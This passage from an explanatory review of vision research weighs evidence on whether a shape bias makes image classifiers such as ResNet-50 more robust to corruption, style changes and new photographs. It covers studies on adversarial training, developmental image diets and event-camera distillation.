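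The study measured three kinds of preference. One was shape bias. Another was how much of its accuracy a network keeps when a filter leaves only the coarse or only the fine detail in a picture. The last was the critical band, the range of detail in which added noise disrupts recognition, which is narrower in people than in networks. Gavrikov correlated each with average accuracy on four groups of tests:

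- pictures like the training images (the ImageNet validation set, the same set with corrected labels, and ImageNetV2)
- corrupted or difficult pictures (ImageNet-C, a set of ten further corruptions, and ImageNet-A)
- changes of depiction (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylised pictures)
- adversarial attacks

No preference predicted success on all four tests. The clearest result for shape bias was a strong negative correlation with accuracy on pictures like the training images. Reliance on coarse detail was meaningfully related only to resistance to attacks. The ability to use very fine detail, which people can barely see, correlated with better results on every test except attacks, though even the best network correctly classified only about 9% of pictures containing only such detail. A narrower critical band tended to accompany higher accuracy on ordinary and corrupted pictures, but that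 trend depended heavily on the adversarially trained networks.

Leaving out the adversarially trained networks also changes the results for shape bias. Among the remaining 33, shape bias is related only to performance under changes of depiction, and that relation is positive and moderate. Among the adversarially trained networks, performance on all four groups rises and then falls as shape bias increases, so an average over both kinds of network doesn't describe either kind well. The table shows how five of the adversarially trained networks perform on corrupted images, with the ordinary ResNet-50 in the top row. The last column is ImageNet-C accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

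| Attack strength in training | Shape bias (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Share kept on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 37 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 54% |
| 1 | 45 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 54% |
| 4 | 62 | 63.9 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 53% |
| 8 | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 53% |

Shape bias more than triples, but the share of accuracy retained on corrupted images stays almost exactly the same. This suggests that relying on shape is not enough to protect a network from corruption.

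Two networks trained with augmentation have nearly the same shape bias but differ in robustness. The one trained on noisy pictures has a shape bias of 51% and scores 44.4% on ImageNet-C, while the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix combined has a shape bias of 52% and scores 59.5%. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe has a shape bias of only 17% but scores 50.0%, well above the ordinary network.

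All 48 networks have the same architecture, so differences in architecture cannot produce correlations among them. Gavrikov reports that many correlations found in earlier collections of mixed architectures disappeared under this restriction. The twenty-model comparison also mixed architectures, so differences in architecture may explain the moderate link it found between shape bias and low corruption error.

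The study's adversarially trained networks differ only in their attack settings, so they are closer to one experiment than to 15 independent cases. Gavrikov notes that a preference that predicts little on its own could still help in combination with others.

### Training on images that mature like an infant's sight

The strongest recent evidence for a link comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Their training images begin as a newborn might see them and gradually reach adult quality. The group fitted curves to published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to control three changes to each image:

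- Acuity. They blur the image strongly at first and less as simulated age increases.
- Colour. They mix a grey version of the image with the colour version, starting from fully grey.
- Contrast sensitivity. They split the image into waves of different widths and delete the weak ones.

If P is the power of the strongest wave in an image and C is contrast sensitivity at a given age, from 0 to 1, then for the first 12 years or so

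deletion threshold = P × β × (1 − C)

where β sets how severe the deletion is at birth. With the group's usual value of 0.0001, a simulated newborn with C near 0 loses every wave weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest. At C = 0.5 the threshold is half as high, and it approaches zero in adulthood. Strong, broad waves carry most of an object's outline, so what disappears is mainly texture.

The group varied how slowly the images matured during training. On ecoset, a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and a clean accuracy of 63.0%. With fast-maturing images, it reached 70% shape bias and 65.0% accuracy. With an intermediate schedule, it reached 83% shape bias but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The slowest schedule produced a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range. The intermediate schedule also raised shape bias substantially in eight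 other architectures, from the small MobileNetV2 to ViT-B/16.

Lu and colleagues then tested ResNet-50s on 16 kinds of degraded image. At high severities, the intermediate version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression. In most cases, networks whose training images matured more slowly were more robust, so robustness and shape bias rose together.

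These networks also did better on a test without cue conflict, in which 16 abstract shapes are hidden in the layout of natural scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with the slowest schedule identified the shape correctly in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised pictures. The networks can evidently use the arrangement of a whole shape, which addresses some of the criticism of the shape bias score.

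It is harder to tell whether shape reliance produced the robustness. Slower maturation raises a network's shape bias, but it also trains the network on more degraded images, some of which resemble the test images. Blurring is one of the test corruptions, and so is JPEG compression, which discards weak detail as the contrast step does. The ordinary network also trained with some blur, but never on images with the weak waves removed.

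Three controls bear on this question:

- To find out which change matters, the group trained networks with each change alone. The contrast step alone gave a shape bias of 73% and improved accuracy under most corruptions. Blurring alone raised shape bias only to 41% and helped mainly against blur and JPEG compression. The broad benefit of the contrast step is what the shape hypothesis predicts. The narrow benefit of blurring looks like ordinary augmentation.
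- To find out whether the order matters, they showed a network the same degradations in random order. Its shape bias was lower for most of training. If shape reliance causes robustness, this network should also be less robust, but the group reports only its shape bias.
- They compared their method with adversarial training, which gave less shape bias and usually less robustness to degraded images, though it did better on JPEG compression.

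The shuffled network is the best test of the hypothesis, because it shares the ordered network's architecture and images but relies less on shape. Comparing the two on corrupted images would give better evidence about the cause than another comparison with an ordinary network.

### Edges learned from an event camera

Distilling a network from a teacher whose input is mostly edges can also encourage it to rely on shape. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used a teacher trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness at each pixel and ignores uniform areas. They trained the student, a ResNet-34 with about 21 million parameters, on ordinary labelled ImageNet photographs and the teacher's outputs for matching recordings.

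The student's shape bias moved much closer to the human level, but its clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. On greyscale images it scored 64.6%, compared with 62.4% for the same network trained without the teacher. This gain in accuracy under shift probably comes more from reduced dependence on colour than from a preference for shape.

The corruption results depend on whether edges survive. The student kept a larger share of its clean accuracy than the ordinary network under strong JPEG compression, which removes fine detail but mostly preserves outlines. Under strong pixelation, which breaks smooth outlines into steps, the ordinary network kept the larger share. Kihara and colleagues interpret this as the student trading dependence on fine texture for dependence on unbroken edges. Even when the student keeps the larger share, it may not classify more images correctly, because it starts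 from a lower clean accuracy. Its share must be about 6% larger than the ordinary network's for the two to be equally accurate. If the ordinary network keeps 50% of its clean accuracy, for example, the student must keep 53%.

### Different answers for different shifts

Relying on shape most plausibly makes a network more robust when the style of depiction changes. In the first table, the network trained on stylised pictures is more accurate than the ordinary one on renditions and sketches, despite being 16 points less accurate on photographs. Stylised pictures look somewhat like paintings, so familiarity could explain part of this advantage. The adversarially trained networks were not trained on stylised pictures, yet their accuracy on renditions rose by almost 5 points as shape bias went from 21% to 45%, before falling along with clean accuracy. On sketches, the best of them was only about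 a point more accurate than the ordinary network.

A high shape bias isn't necessary even on renditions. The ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe has a shape bias of 17% and scores 41.6%, slightly more than the network trained only on stylised pictures.

For noise, blur and weather, the evidence suggests that shape bias is a by-product of some methods that improve robustness, rather than the cause of the improvement. Edge maps and adversarial training both raised shape bias without making networks more robust to corruption, while some augmentation methods and training recipes improved robustness with little or no increase in shape bias. The main reason for doubt is the large gains in networks trained on maturing images, because no one has yet separated the effect of shape bias from that of the degraded training images.

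Relying strongly on shape seems to be a disadvantage on newly collected photographs. The network trained only on stylised pictures scores 48.6% on ImageNetV2, compared with 63.1% for the ordinary one. On ImageNet-A, Gavrikov found clear improvements only among networks with a strong preference for texture. An animal's fur is good evidence of its species in an ordinary photograph, so a network that doesn't use it loses useful information.

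Shape bias is also a poor guide for comparing networks of the same design. Across the 48 ResNet-50s, clean accuracy correlated at 0.79 with average performance on the other tests, excluding stylised pictures and attacks. Shape bias was less consistently related to performance under shift.

In their repeated experiments, Mummadi and colleagues compared DenseNet-121 with MobileNetV2, which has less than half as many parameters. When both were trained on ordinary photographs, MobileNetV2 gave more shape answers (90 out of 400, compared with 55) but was less accurate on corrupted images (56.5%, compared with 62.7%). It was also less robust than DenseNet-121 with each of the six other kinds of training the group tried. Training on stylised photographs raised MobileNetV2's accuracy on corrupted images to 72.2%, well above that of DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary photographs.
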